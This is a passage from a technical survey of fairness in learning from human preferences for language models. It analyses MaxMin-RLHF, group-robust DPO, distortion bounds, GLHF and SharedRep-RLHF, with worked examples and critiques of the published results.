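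The smaller group does better under MaxMin than under pooled training in all twelve comparisons. The larger group does worse under MaxMin in only three, by 0.28, 1.05 and 0.28 points, and in those three the smaller group gains 16.0, 4.3 and 8.9 points. MaxMin raises the weighted average in all twelve. In one of the three cases, the 2:1 scores for concise and informative answers, it would have lowered the average if the larger group had outnumbered the smaller by more than about four to one.

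If only the margin above 50 percent counts as satisfaction, the apparent price ranges from −16 to −170 percent. The paper's summary reports average gains of more than 16 percent and minority gains of more than 33 percent. If gains are measured as relative increases and groups count equally, only the schoolchild and PhD groups at 10:1 reach both figures.

### Why this is not a free gain

The figures in the last column can be negative because the baseline is a pooled model rather than the utilitarian optimum. Researchers disagree about how far pooled training falls short of that optimum. Gölz and colleagues showed that the worst-case shortfall can grow exponentially as people's choices become more sharply determined by their rewards. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyze RLHF with reward clipping, which limits extreme rewards, and call it "a decent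 utilitarian aligner" in the subtitle. If they are right about typical cases, a well-trained pooled model might be an acceptable substitute for the missing utilitarian baseline.

However, the pooled models in this experiment don't look well trained. Raising a group's share of the data from half to ten elevenths should help that group. For the schoolchild group, the reward model's accuracy rose from 66.8 to 71.6 percent, but the policy's win rate fell from 56.0 to 55.1. The larger groups in the other two pairs gained less than a quarter of a point each. Either PPO made little use of the reward model, or the test was too small to detect the improvement.

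Chakraborty and colleagues could have trained the right baseline without collecting new data. They already had a reward model for each group, so they could have set the relative scale of the two rewards, weighted them ten to one, and optimized the sum. Suppose such a policy had win rates of 65 percent with the schoolchild group and 40 percent with the PhD group. Its weighted average would be 62.7 percent, compared with 57.7 for MaxMin, and the price of fairness would be 8 percent instead of −6.5. These win rates are invented, but the published results don't rule them out.

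MaxMin also appears to have been trained on balanced data, even where the table compares it with a pooled model trained at 10:1. The results list one MaxMin model per pair of groups, and the described setup has 30 training users from each group. Only the 1:1 rows compare the methods on similar data, and in those rows the average rises by 4.8, 1.4 and 2.4 points.

Some of this rise probably reflects quality that both groups want. If the two groups disagreed about every answer, as their contradictory instructions suggest, each win with one group would be a loss with the other, and their win rates would add up to 100 percent. The sums are between 110.5 and 117.5 percent for MaxMin, and between 99.9 and 101 percent for pooled training at 10:1. The pooled models seem mostly to have traded one group's satisfaction for the other's, while MaxMin improved something both groups rewarded, perhaps accuracy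 or clarity.

The reward-model accuracies support the same conclusion. At a 1:1 ratio, a single model predicted 66.8 percent of one group's choices and 70.4 percent of the other's. When the groups disagree about a pair of responses, the model can match only one group, so if both groups judged the same pairs, they must have agreed on at least 37 percent of them. With that much agreement, a policy can improve for both groups at once, and a small loss in average satisfaction would not be surprising. It would be weak evidence about the loss for groups that want incompatible things.

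GPT-4 simulated the annotators during training and judged the responses during testing, so responses that match any GPT-4 bias the two instructions don't override would count as satisfying both groups. For example, longer answers or a more confident tone could raise both win rates without making any real user happier.

The gains could also be due to chance. With 50 prompts, a win rate near 55 percent has a standard error of about 7 points, and the difference between two independent win rates has a standard error of about 10. Even the largest gain, 16 points, is only 1.6 standard errors. Many of the published rates can't come from exactly 50 wins and losses (57.78 percent matches 26 out of 45), so the rates apparently exclude some judgments, and the standard errors may be a little larger.

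Averaged over all twelve comparisons, the smaller groups gain 8.6 points and the larger groups 1.2. But the comparisons share only three MaxMin models, so each mean still has a standard error of about 4.5 points if the tests are independent. The smaller groups' gain is probably real, but the larger groups' gain is indistinguishable from zero, and a true loss of 5 points is quite possible. With a 10:1 ratio of larger to smaller group, a loss that size would lower the weighted average by almost 4 points, even with the smaller group's gain included.

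### Separate reward models in later tests

Two studies from 2026 tested only the first half of the method, which groups annotators and fits a separate reward model to each group. Neither trained a policy. Gopinadh and colleagues simulated 60 raters who made 971 comparisons. A third of the raters preferred concise answers, a third detailed and a third technical. A pooled reward model predicted 56.2 percent of the choices in the group it predicted best and about 40 percent in each of the others. With a separate model for each cluster of raters, accuracy rose to 63.5 percent in the first group and to 68.8 and 73.1 percent in the others, although the clusters matched the true groups only moderately well.

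So every group gained, including the one that pooling had favored. But the pooled model was less accurate overall than random guessing, which makes it an easy baseline to beat. Three reward models can also each suit their own cluster without any trade-off. The trade-off begins when one language model has to choose a response length for everyone, which this experiment did not test.

The gain nearly disappears with less artificial annotators. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) divided 21 workers into two clusters and trained a reward model for each. The two models correctly predicted 53.2 and 52.7 percent of held-out choices, compared with 52.1 percent for a single model trained on all 21 workers. The workers may have had similar tastes, or the clustering may have missed their differences. In either case, reward models this close to chance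 would give MaxMin-RLHF very little information about which group is worst off.

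## When the model knows the user's group

MaxMin-RLHF trains one policy for everyone, so groups with different tastes have to share the same answers. Much of this conflict disappears if the model can answer each group differently. Brodkey and colleagues illustrate this with two equally common groups that each like only one of two responses. As with the nurses and patients, every shared policy has an average satisfaction of one half. A group-conditioned policy, which receives the user's group along with the prompt, raises both the average and the worst-group satisfaction to 1, because it always gives each group the response it likes. The price of fairness is zero in both cases. Chatbots with user accounts often already have some information about the user's group from custom instructions, settings and memory of earlier conversations.

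The same reasoning works for any number of groups and any rewards. If each group can have its own answers, raising one group's reward doesn't lower any other's. For two groups, the utility set is a rectangle, and its upper-right corner has both the highest average and the highest minimum. This holds for any group weights and any choice of zero on each group's reward scale. Shirali and colleagues object that the maximin choice depends on arbitrary zeros, but that dependence doesn't matter in this ideal case.

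Ramesh and colleagues derive the policy at that corner when training includes a KL penalty:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x, g) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x, g)\, e^{r_g(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This is the ordinary RLHF formula with the group $g$ added to the prompt. It contains no group weights, so developers aim for the same policy whether they train for the average or for the worst-off group.

The rectangle requires a separate KL limit for each group. In the earlier chatbot example, the reference model explains blood tests technically 90 percent of the time, so always giving nurses the technical answer requires a divergence of 0.105, while always giving patients the plain one requires 2.30. If the developer limits only the average divergence over all conversations, more divergence for one group leaves less for the other. Any other loss comes from limited data, a model too small to learn every group's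 preferences, or imperfect training.

### Training on the worst group's loss

Group-robust preference optimization, the 2024 method of Ramesh and colleagues, aims at these remaining losses. It adds a description of the group to the prompt and trains the language model directly on labeled choices, without a reward model. Ordinary DPO minimizes the average loss over all choices, so a group can end up with a high loss if it supplied little data or if its preferences are hard to learn. The robust version minimizes the highest group loss:

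$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_g\; L_g(\pi) \;=\; \min_{\pi}\;\max_{\alpha}\;\sum_g \alpha_g L_g(\pi).$$

Here $L_g$ is the average DPO loss on group $g$'s choices, and the weights $\alpha_g$ are nonnegative and sum to 1. The right-hand side describes a game between two players. One chooses the policy to lower the weighted loss, and the other chooses the weights to raise it. The algorithm alternates between them:

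1. Draw a group with probability equal to its share of the data, then draw one of its recorded choices.
2. Compute the loss on that choice and divide it by the group's share of the data. Multiply the group's weight by the exponential of this number times a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. Adjust the policy to make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The size of the adjustment is proportional to the group's new weight, again divided by its share of the data.

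Dividing each group's loss by its share of the data makes up for small groups being drawn less often. Because the updates multiply, a group whose loss stays higher soon gets most of the weight. Suppose two groups are the same size, and one keeps a loss of 0.7 while the other keeps a loss of 0.4. With a step size of 0.1, the weights move from 50:50 to about 65:35 after ten draws from each group, and to about 95:5 after fifty.

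Ramesh and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps the expected worst-group loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$. Cutting this excess to a tenth can therefore take a hundred times as many steps, and the constant grows as the smallest group's share of the data shrinks. The proof requires a convex loss, so the guarantee applies when developers train only the model's final layer but not when they train the whole network. It also applies only to the average of the parameters over all steps, whereas developers usually keep the parameters from the last step.

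More basically, the group with the highest loss may not be the least satisfied. No model can bring a group's average loss below 0.67 if its members pick the response they prefer only 60 percent of the time, or below 0.20 if they pick it 95 percent of the time. The algorithm would keep shifting weight to the first group even after learning its preferences perfectly, although its members hardly mind which response they get. Brodkey and colleagues add that a group without the highest loss can still be far from its own lowest achievable loss, and that the objective does not correct this.

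### Tests with two simulated groups

Ramesh and colleagues first tested the method on a small artificial problem with two groups, eight possible actions and 300 recorded choices. They compared it with ordinary training and with importance sampling, which weights each choice in inverse proportion to its group's size. They measured the worst group's loss on new data and its reward error, the reward a group loses when the policy's most probable action is not the best one for that group. Each result is an average over 20 runs.

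When the groups differed only in size, in a 20 to 80 ratio, the robust method did best, but only slightly better than importance sampling. When the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, importance sampling was identical to ordinary training, and the robust method had a lower worst-group loss and reward error than both. Its advantage was clearest when the groups differed in both size and difficulty.

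In this main test, the published formulas give both groups the same reward for every action in every situation, so the groups don't disagree. But the formulas list the relevant features in a different order for each group, and the policy has only four adjustable numbers. These would have to be (1, 3, 1, 3) to match one group's rewards and (3, 1, 3, 1) to match the other's. A larger model could satisfy both groups completely, so they compete only because the policy's capacity is limited.

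An appendix reports the opposite setup, in which both groups have identical features but different rewards, so the policy cannot tell the groups apart and the conflict is real. When the groups were equal in size but differed in difficulty, robust DPO again had the lowest worst-group reward error. Ramesh and colleagues also tried a robust version of identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that trains toward a fixed margin between the chosen and rejected responses. Robust IPO had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO but a higher worst-group reward error, so lowering the worst group's loss can leave the worst-off group with less reward. They attribute the higher reward error to overfitting.

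### Survey answers from five countries

To test on real opinions, Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, an open model with two billion parameters, on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of people in each country who picked each answer. The groups were Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each prompt named the country and asked for the best of the listed answers. The researchers first trained the model to give the country's most popular answer, then used either ordinary or robust IPO to train it on pairs of that answer and a randomly chosen alternative.

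Over five runs, robust IPO had a lower worst-group loss and a higher worst-group accuracy, so it more often ranked the popular answer above the alternative. It also narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups' losses. Only groups 2 and 5 gained weight during training. These are Egypt and Japan if the numbering follows the paper's list of countries. In that case, scarce data did not cause the extra weight, because Egypt supplied 570 questions and Japan 712, compared with 376 for India and 309 for China. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that these groups' answers were inherently harder for the base model to classify.

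For this test and the synthetic ones, the paper reports worst-group results and charts for individual groups, but no average across groups, even in the appendices. The loss in average satisfaction is therefore unknown. The worst-group results are also imprecise. The test set is a tenth of the data and includes about 31 questions for China, so a single question changes that country's accuracy by three percentage points. Also, a model that predicts a country's most popular answer would not necessarily satisfy a user from that country, who may hold a different view.

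Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers little advantage over standard training when the groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn. We would expect this from the formula for $\pi^*$, since the two objectives differ only in how they use limited data and capacity when the group is in the prompt. Both models in the country test saw the country's name, so the comparison measures the effect of the robust objective, not the value of knowing the group.

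### Why the best average is itself uncertain

Calculating the price of fairness requires the highest achievable average, but developers who have only people's choices may be unable to find the policy that achieves it. Distortion measures the resulting loss. Gölz and colleagues study it in the Bradley-Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1 and each difference in utility multiplied by a number $s$, which measures how sharply choices follow utility. (They call this number $\beta$, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.)

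In their central example, a minority gets a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from all the others. The majority gets 0 from the special response and a small utility from each of the others. Suppose that small utility is 0.1 and $s$ is 5. If the minority makes up 19.9 percent of the population, its strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel, so every comparison between two responses comes out 50–50. Yet the special response has an average utility of 0.199 and each of the others only 0.080. If each user makes one comparison and the data has no group labels, a developer can't learn which response is special, however much data there is. With many responses to choose from, the developer will almost certainly pick a wrong one.

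As the majority's small utility approaches zero and the number of responses grows, the ratio between the two averages approaches

$$D(s)=\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}.$$

No method can guarantee a lower distortion from one unlabeled comparison per user. The table gives values calculated from this formula.

| Sharpness $s$ | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Unavoidable worst-case distortion | Share of the best average lost |
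|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 8% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 24% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 61% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 80% |

More consistent choices make the problem worse. When people nearly always pick what they prefer, a slight preference and a strong one produce the same data. At $s=5$, the possible loss from not knowing how much people care far exceeds the 11.1 percent ceiling on the price of fairness for two equal groups.

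A pooled baseline can therefore hide a large price. In the example with the 19.9 percent minority, the maximin policy gives the special response one time in eleven, so both groups have an average utility of 0.091. The price of fairness is 54 percent, but it appears to be −13 percent if the baseline is a pooled model that always gives one of the other responses.

Group labels remove the difficulty in this example. The minority would choose the special response over any other 99.3 percent of the time, while the majority would choose the alternative over the special response 62 percent of the time. Bradley-Terry rewards fitted to each group would differ between the two responses by 1 for the minority and 0.1 for the majority. Without labels, even several comparisons from each user may not help. Gölz and colleagues prove that their bound still holds with such data for any method that rarely gives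 a response that loses to every other one by majority vote. RLHF meets this condition.

The worst-case distortion of Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) exactly equals the unavoidable minimum. NLHF looks for a policy that no other available policy would beat on average in pairwise choices. The worst-case distortion of RLHF is at least about $s$ for large $s$, twice the minimum, and the exponential growth that Gölz and colleagues found can occur once KL divergence is limited.

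The construction for the exponential case has three responses. Most people get a utility of 1 from response C, a little from A and nothing from B, while a tiny minority cares only about B. Annotators mostly compare A or B with C, so the pooled reward model fits those comparisons well but wrongly gives B a higher reward than A. The reference model almost never produces C, and the KL limit keeps training from changing that. The trained policy therefore gives almost everyone B.

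Oko and colleagues trace this exponential growth to a mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and those that the reference model tends to give. When the two match, the distortion of RLHF with clipped rewards is at most proportional to $s$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. With a mismatch, in what they call a representative regime, distortion grows roughly as $s$ times $B$, where $B$ is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the comparisons and its probability under the reference model. If a response is 100 times as common in the comparisons as in the reference model's output, $B$ is at least 4.6. Developers can avoid the mismatch by having annotators compare the reference model's own responses, but not if they reuse comparisons collected for a different model.

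Oko and colleagues conclude that diverse preferences alone do not usually make RLHF break down. But the table shows that a distortion proportional to $s$ can still be large, so a pooled model may be far from the best average satisfaction even if it is close to the best that comparisons permit.

Distortion also combines everyone's losses into one number. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) instead studies what causes the shortfall for each participant or group. Of two policies with the same distortion, one can spread the loss evenly while the other concentrates it on one group, and only the second would concern a developer who cares about the worst-off.

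### A guarantee for overlapping groups

Brodkey and colleagues apply the distortion bound to each group separately. If groups don't overlap, a developer can run NLHF on each one. But a woman over 45 who works from home belongs to several groups at once and can receive only one answer. Treating every combination of groups as its own group would solve this, but 20 groups have up to about a million combinations, which would leave very little data for each.

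Their algorithm, groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), handles one prompt with a fixed list of candidate responses. It keeps a weight and a mix of responses for each group. When a new user arrives for training, it works as follows:

1. Blend the mixes of all the groups the user belongs to, in proportion to the groups' weights and learning rates.
2. Draw one response from the blend and another at random from the rest, and ask the user to choose.
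3. In each of the user's groups, shift the mix toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one, staying within the KL limit.
4. Raise the weight of each of these groups whose mix did better than the blend on this comparison, and lower the weight of those whose mix did worse.

The final policy averages the blends from all rounds. GLHF does not require identifying the worst-off group, so it avoids the comparison of reward levels that makes MaxMin-RLHF fragile.

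The guarantee holds for all groups at once. When a group's members choose between the learned policy and any fixed mix of responses within the KL limit, the mix's probability of winning exceeds its probability of losing by at most a small margin. This margin shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of the group's members in the training data, and depends only logarithmically on the number of groups. With enough data, each group's satisfaction is at least $1/D(s)$ times the best level a fixed mix could achieve for that group.

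The guarantee is stronger for like-minded groups. Suppose $s$ is 5 and a group's best fixed mix of responses gives its members an average utility of 0.75, while they would average 0.80 if each received their own favorite response. The general bound guarantees them an average of only 0.30. The bound for like-minded groups guarantees 0.67, because it subtracts about 1.5 times the 0.05 gap between the two averages from 0.75. If all members share a favorite response that the KL limit allows, the distortion approaches 1.

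A policy that does well for every group can do worse for the population as a whole. In another of Brodkey and colleagues' examples, three equally common types of user all want the same response. The first group contains types 1 and 2, and the second contains types 2 and 3. A policy that gives the response only to type 2 satisfies half of each group but only a third of all users, because type 2 belongs to both groups. Adding a group that contains all users avoids this problem.

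### The coffee-rating study

Brodkey and colleagues measured the value of group labels using the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. They converted the ratings to utilities from 0 to 1 and gave each algorithm one comparison per person, with the higher-rated coffee always winning and ties broken at random. The six groups were the full set of 3,369 respondents, people aged 45 and over, women, parents, people who worked from home, and people who rated their own coffee expertise at 4 or below. Each policy was a mix of the four coffees, with a KL divergence of at most 0.5 from an equal mix.

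Brodkey and colleagues trained on nine tenths of the respondents and computed distortion from the other tenth's ratings. Here distortion is a measured ratio for each group, not a worst case, and a group-conditioned policy can bring it below 1.

| Policy | Worst-group distortion | Distortion for all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with six groups | 1.08 | 0.992 |
| GLHF without group labels | 1.25 | 1.012 |
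| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.005 |
| Equal mix of coffees, no training | 1.12 | above 1.012 |

With GLHF, the worst-served group got about 93 percent of the satisfaction that its own best fixed mix would have given it, compared with 78 percent under NLHF. The 95 percent interval for the difference in distortion runs from 0.15 to 0.25. Average satisfaction was also about 1.3 percent higher than under NLHF. But the study doesn't measure the price of fairness, because it includes no policy that was given the same labels and trained for the highest average satisfaction.

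Training without labels left the worst-served group worse off than no training. Both NLHF and unlabeled GLHF raised average satisfaction above that of the equal mix but lowered it in several groups. Brodkey and colleagues then raised the KL limit from 0.05 to 1, which let the policy move further from the equal mix. Under NLHF, the population as a whole did better, but women, people over 45 and people with less coffee expertise did worse. With labels, the same change reduced worst-group distortion from 1.110 to 1.072. More training can therefore raise average satisfaction but hurt the worst-off group when one policy serves everyone, and improve both when the model knows the groups.

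In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" as each of sixteen personas, who differed in age, education, technical background and preferred style. Worst-group distortion was 1.07 with GLHF, 1.36 with NLHF and 1.74 for an equal mix of the answers, two of which were factually wrong. The direction is the same as for coffee, but one model's simulated ratings are weak evidence about real users.

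Both studies are exploratory. Brodkey and colleagues chose several groups because their tastes differed from the population's, and they had looked at the coffee data before setting part of it aside for choosing groups. This probably makes labels look more valuable than they would be for typical groups. The distortions also depend on assigning a utility of zero to the lowest rating. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among a language model's possible answers, and the coffee study has no equivalent of different prompts.

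The results also don't test the guarantee. With 95 percent confidence, the published formula limits the margin for people over 45 to about 2.6, which is too loose to be informative because a margin can never exceed 1. Lowering the limit to 0.1 would take close to 200,000 people in that group. $D(s)$ is also infinite when choices follow ratings exactly, as they did here, so the theory puts no limit on distortion. NLHF still came within about half a percent of the best average from a fixed mix, which shows that actual distortion can be tiny even in this case.

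Noisier choices reduced the benefit of labels. Brodkey and colleagues repeated the coffee study with random pairs of coffees and a sharpness of 1 or ½, at which people often choose the lower-rated coffee. GLHF then had a slightly higher worst-group distortion than the untrained equal mix, though it still did better than NLHF.

### When the group is unknown or uncertain

Without any information about the user's group, the model has to use one policy for everyone, and the full price of fairness applies. GLHF needs group membership both in training and in use. MaxMin-RLHF can infer annotators' clusters from their recorded choices, but a new user has no such record. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if the information about the user is unrelated to preferences, no method can improve on the bound of Gölz and colleagues in the worst case.

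In practice, a model usually has partial information about a user's group, because it may guess the group from the user's writing or settings and sometimes be wrong. Suppose 80 percent of users want one response and 20 percent want another. Each user values the response they want at 1 and the other at 0, and the model's group label is equally accurate for both groups. The values below are calculated for this invented case, with both policies seeing the same label.

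| Accuracy of the label | Utilitarian optimum: majority / minority | Its average | Maximin policy: both groups | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 37.5% |
| 60% | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 25% |
| 70% | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 12.5% |
| 80% | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0% |
| 95% | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0% |

The maximin policy always follows the label, so a more accurate label helps both groups and steadily lowers the price of fairness. A developer who maximizes the average ignores the label until its accuracy reaches the majority's share of users. When the majority is 80 percent of users and the label is 70 percent accurate, a user labeled as minority is still more likely to belong to the majority, so serving the majority's response gives the higher average. (At exactly 80 percent accuracy, following the label and ignoring it give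 the same average, and the table shows the results of following it.) The smaller the minority, the more accurate the label must be before training for the average gives that minority anything. If the minority makes up 5 percent of users, the label has to be right more than 95 percent of the time.

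## When the worst-off group has little data

The bounds from operations research assume that the decision maker knows every group's utility. Developers have to estimate it from recorded choices, and they may have very few from the group that most needs help. Maximin training then follows a poor estimate, which can lower average satisfaction without raising worst-group satisfaction. This loss comes on top of the price of fairness. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy that training actually produces, then

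$$A(\pi_{\mathrm{util}})-A(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{A(\pi_{\mathrm{util}})-A(\pi_{\mathrm{fair}})}_{\text{cost of fairness}}+\underbrace{A(\pi_{\mathrm{fair}})-A(\hat\pi)}_{\text{cost of estimation}}.$$

### How a small sample becomes a wrong reward

Theorists usually assume that a group's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and response. With $n_g$ comparisons from group $g$, the error in the estimated weights then has an upper bound proportional to $\sqrt{d/n_g}$, so halving this bound takes four times as many comparisons. If a minority supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons and the majority supplies the rest, the bound is about ten times as high for the minority.

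Training for the average dilutes errors in a small group's estimated reward. If a group has a weight of 10 percent, an error of 0.2 in its reward changes the weighted average by only 0.02. Maximin training counts the same error in full whenever that group appears to be worst off.

In an invented example, a chatbot can explain a blood test in three ways, and nurses and patients count equally.

| Answer | Nurses' reward | Patients' reward | Average |
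|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Plain, with the figures | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Plain, with vague reassurance | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 |

With exact rewards, the maximin policy gives the plain answer with figures, and the price of fairness is 14 percent. But if a small sample leads the developer to mix up the patients' rewards for the two plain answers, assigning each answer the other's reward, maximin training chooses vague reassurance. The average then falls by 43 percent, and the patients' reward drops from 0.4 to 0.2 instead of rising to 0.6. A developer who maximizes the average picks the technical answer with either set of rewards.

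Under the Bradley-Terry model, patients choose the figures over the reassurance 60 percent of the time. If we sample 20 such choices, patients choose the reassurance more often than the figures in about one sample in eight. With 200 choices per sample, this happens in about one sample in 500.

Optimization makes matters worse because it favors responses whose rewards are overestimated. If a group likes 100 responses equally and each estimated reward has an independent standard error of 0.2, the highest estimate will be about 0.5 too high on average. The algorithm that *SharedRep-RLHF* analyzes therefore subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the estimated reward. But the penalty is the same for every group, so it doesn't account for one group having less data than another.

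### Following the wrong group

A poor estimate can also make the wrong group look worst off, even if developers have fixed the zero of each reward scale. Suppose the patients' true reward under the current policy is 0.5 and the nurses' is 0.6. If the patients' estimate has a standard error of 0.2 and the nurses' is exact, the patients appear better off 31 percent of the time. Training then tries to raise the nurses' reward, even though the nurses are already better served.

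The reward models stay fixed during training, so an error in one of them can cause such a mistake in every round. The mistake would matter little if it changed from round to round. When groups conflict, the maximin policy often gives them equal rewards, so training has to alternate between them anyway.

The worst-off group can easily change with a model's random seed. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) compared pairs of predictive models (not language models) that differed in their random seed. The subgroup with the lowest accuracy changed in 52.8 to 63.8 percent of pairs.

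*SharedRep-RLHF* gives a number of comparisons that is enough to identify the worst-off group and train for it. One part of this number grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted shortfall in the maximin objective. The other part, the extra data needed to identify the worst-off group, grows roughly as $1/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between that group and the closest other group. Halving the gap therefore multiplies this part by about 16.

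The fourth power is probably too pessimistic. With $N$ comparisons, the reward error shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. The proof bounds a KL divergence by a multiple of this error, then takes a square root to bound the error in the measured gap. For small reward errors, the divergence shrinks with the square of the reward error, so a tighter proof could bring the requirement close to $1/\Delta^2$.

The theorem also measures the gap by how widely each group's ideal policy spreads probability over responses. This measure relies on the lemma that fails when the zero points of the groups' rewards are arbitrary. The published version of *SharedRep-RLHF* responds that its linear reward model makes rewards comparable across groups, but the model sets those zero points by assumption rather than inferring them from the recorded choices.

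### A feature layer shared by all groups

MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's reward only from that group's choices. *SharedRep-RLHF* tries to use everybody's choices by writing the reward as

$$r_g(x,y)=\phi(x,y)^\top B\,w_g.$$

The vector $\phi(x,y)$ contains $d$ features of the prompt and response, taken from a language model. The matrix $B$, which all groups share, combines these features into $K$ traits, such as brevity or correctness. Each group has its own weights $w_g$ on the traits. With GPT-2's 768 features and two traits, a minority's data has to determine only two weights instead of 768, because the traits are learned from the whole population.

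According to *SharedRep-RLHF*, this makes every group's error shrink with the size of the whole dataset, as $1/\sqrt N$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n_g}$. That cannot be true in general when there are at least as many traits as groups. With two groups and two traits, the first trait can be the majority's entire reward and the second the minority's. The best fit is then two separate reward models, and extra choices from the majority reveal nothing about the minority. This objection applies to all the experiments, which have two groups and either 2 or 16 traits.

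Any gain must therefore come from how the networks learn. Training on the film reviews used batches of 512 comparisons and made five passes through the data. If each of the 25,000 reviews in the IMDb training set supplied one comparison, a 1 percent minority had about 250, less than one batch. Its separate reward model would have received about five updates, and the shared layer more than 200. Training the separate model for longer might have closed part of the gap.

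Liu et al., in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, have a different objection to shared-representation assumptions, which they consider restrictive. Their method allows individual adjustments to the reward model alongside any structure people share.

### Film reviews at four minority shares

In the film-review experiment, the majority wants brevity and the minority mostly wants positive text. The minority's share of the data ranged from 1 to 20 percent. The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows how far the population-weighted average falls below that of a maximin policy trained on the true rewards. That policy scored 0.808 for the minority and 0.848 for the majority.

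| Minority share | MaxMin-RLHF: minority / majority | Shared layer: minority / majority | Average lost: MaxMin / shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 / 0.445 | 0.687 / 0.693 | 47% / 18% |
| 5% | 0.628 / 0.567 | 0.690 / 0.670 | 33% / 21% |
| 10% | 0.647 / 0.592 | 0.706 / 0.767 | 29% / 10% |
| 20% | 0.673 / 0.523 | 0.725 / 0.750 | 34% / 11% |

The shared layer raises both groups' scores at every share. At a 1 percent share, the minority gains 0.097 and the majority gains 0.248, so better estimation improves both the average and the minimum score.

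The majority's scores under MaxMin-RLHF are the most surprising. Even when the majority supplied 99 percent of the data and wanted only short text, it scored 0.445. Training may have spent most of its rounds optimizing for the minority's badly estimated reward, which helped neither group. This can't be confirmed from the scores alone, because poor reinforcement learning could produce the same pattern.

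*SharedRep-RLHF* concludes from a chart that MaxMin-RLHF needs a minority share of about 20 percent before the two groups approach parity. The detailed scores don't show that threshold. The minority scores higher than the majority at every share, and the gap is smallest at 10 percent (0.055) and largest at 20 percent (0.150). More data steadily raises the minority's score, from 0.590 to 0.673, but even at 20 percent the score is far below 0.808.

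The price of fairness can't be calculated without a policy trained for the highest average, but the majority scores limit how large it could be. Scores cannot exceed 1, and the policy trained on true rewards has a weighted average of about 0.84 or 0.85, so that policy's price of fairness is at most 16 percent. By comparison, MaxMin-RLHF loses 29 to 47 percent to estimation and training errors.

A chat experiment shows why the minority's score is a poor substitute for the lowest group score. The majority mostly wanted harmless answers, and the minority wanted only helpful ones. With a 1 percent minority, which supplied about 100 of 10,000 comparisons, the shared layer raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017. *SharedRep-RLHF* counts this as an improvement. But the majority scored lower than the minority under both methods, and its score fell from −0.119 to −0.329 with the shared layer.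 If the two groups' scores are on comparable scales, the shared layer lowered both the average and the minimum.

### Why the shared layer loses on mathematics

In the experiment on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, both groups gave correctness a weight of 20 percent. The majority gave the remaining 80 percent to brevity, while the minority gave it to Socratic explanation. A maximin policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.415 for the minority and 0.784 for the majority.

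| Minority share | MaxMin-RLHF: minority / majority | Shared layer: minority / majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 / 0.405 | 0.310 / 0.598 |
| 10% | 0.194 / 0.574 | 0.293 / 0.587 |
| 15% | 0.317 / 0.538 | 0.277 / 0.530 |
| 20% | 0.296 / 0.522 | 0.270 / 0.599 |

The shared layer helped the minority most when the minority's share was 5 percent. The minority scored 0.288 with the shared layer and 0.137 under MaxMin-RLHF. At that share, the majority scored 0.687 under MaxMin-RLHF, its highest score with that method at any share. MaxMin-RLHF appears to have served the majority at the minority's expense in that run, although maximin training is meant to do the reverse.

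At 15 and 20 percent, the minority does better with its own reward model. One likely reason is that sharing helps only while a group's own data is scarce. The groups here have little in common besides correctness, so the shared layer learns mostly about brevity from the majority's choices, which conflicts with long explanations. Once the minority supplies enough choices, a separate model can learn the Socratic style without that influence.

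This explanation is incomplete, because with the shared layer the minority's score falls from 0.310 to 0.270 as its share rises from 1 to 20 percent, although more data should raise the score. Under MaxMin-RLHF the score falls, then rises, then falls again. The published error margins are 0.004 or less, far smaller than these swings, so they probably don't cover differences between training runs. The crossover may be partly due to chance, and locating it would take repeated runs.

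At 20 percent, MaxMin-RLHF scores higher than the shared layer for the minority, but it lowers the population-weighted average by 2.2 points for each point the minority gains. At 15 percent, it scores higher for both groups.

### Giving scarce choices more weight

Developers can also give a small group's choices more weight when fitting the reward model. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested this on personalized reward models. These models receive a user's identifier and past choices, so the groups compete only for the model's capacity and training.

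Each dataset has a 15 percent minority. The table gives the percentage of choices that each reward model predicted correctly. The overall figures for training only on the minority are calculated from the group results.

| Dataset and training | Minority | Majority | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, ordinary | 70.3 | 89.3 | 86.5 |
| PersonalLLM, minority weighted up | 73.3 | 90.1 | 87.6 |
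| PersonalLLM, then minority only | 86.7 | 74.5 | 76.3 |
| PersonalLLM, PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 88.7 |
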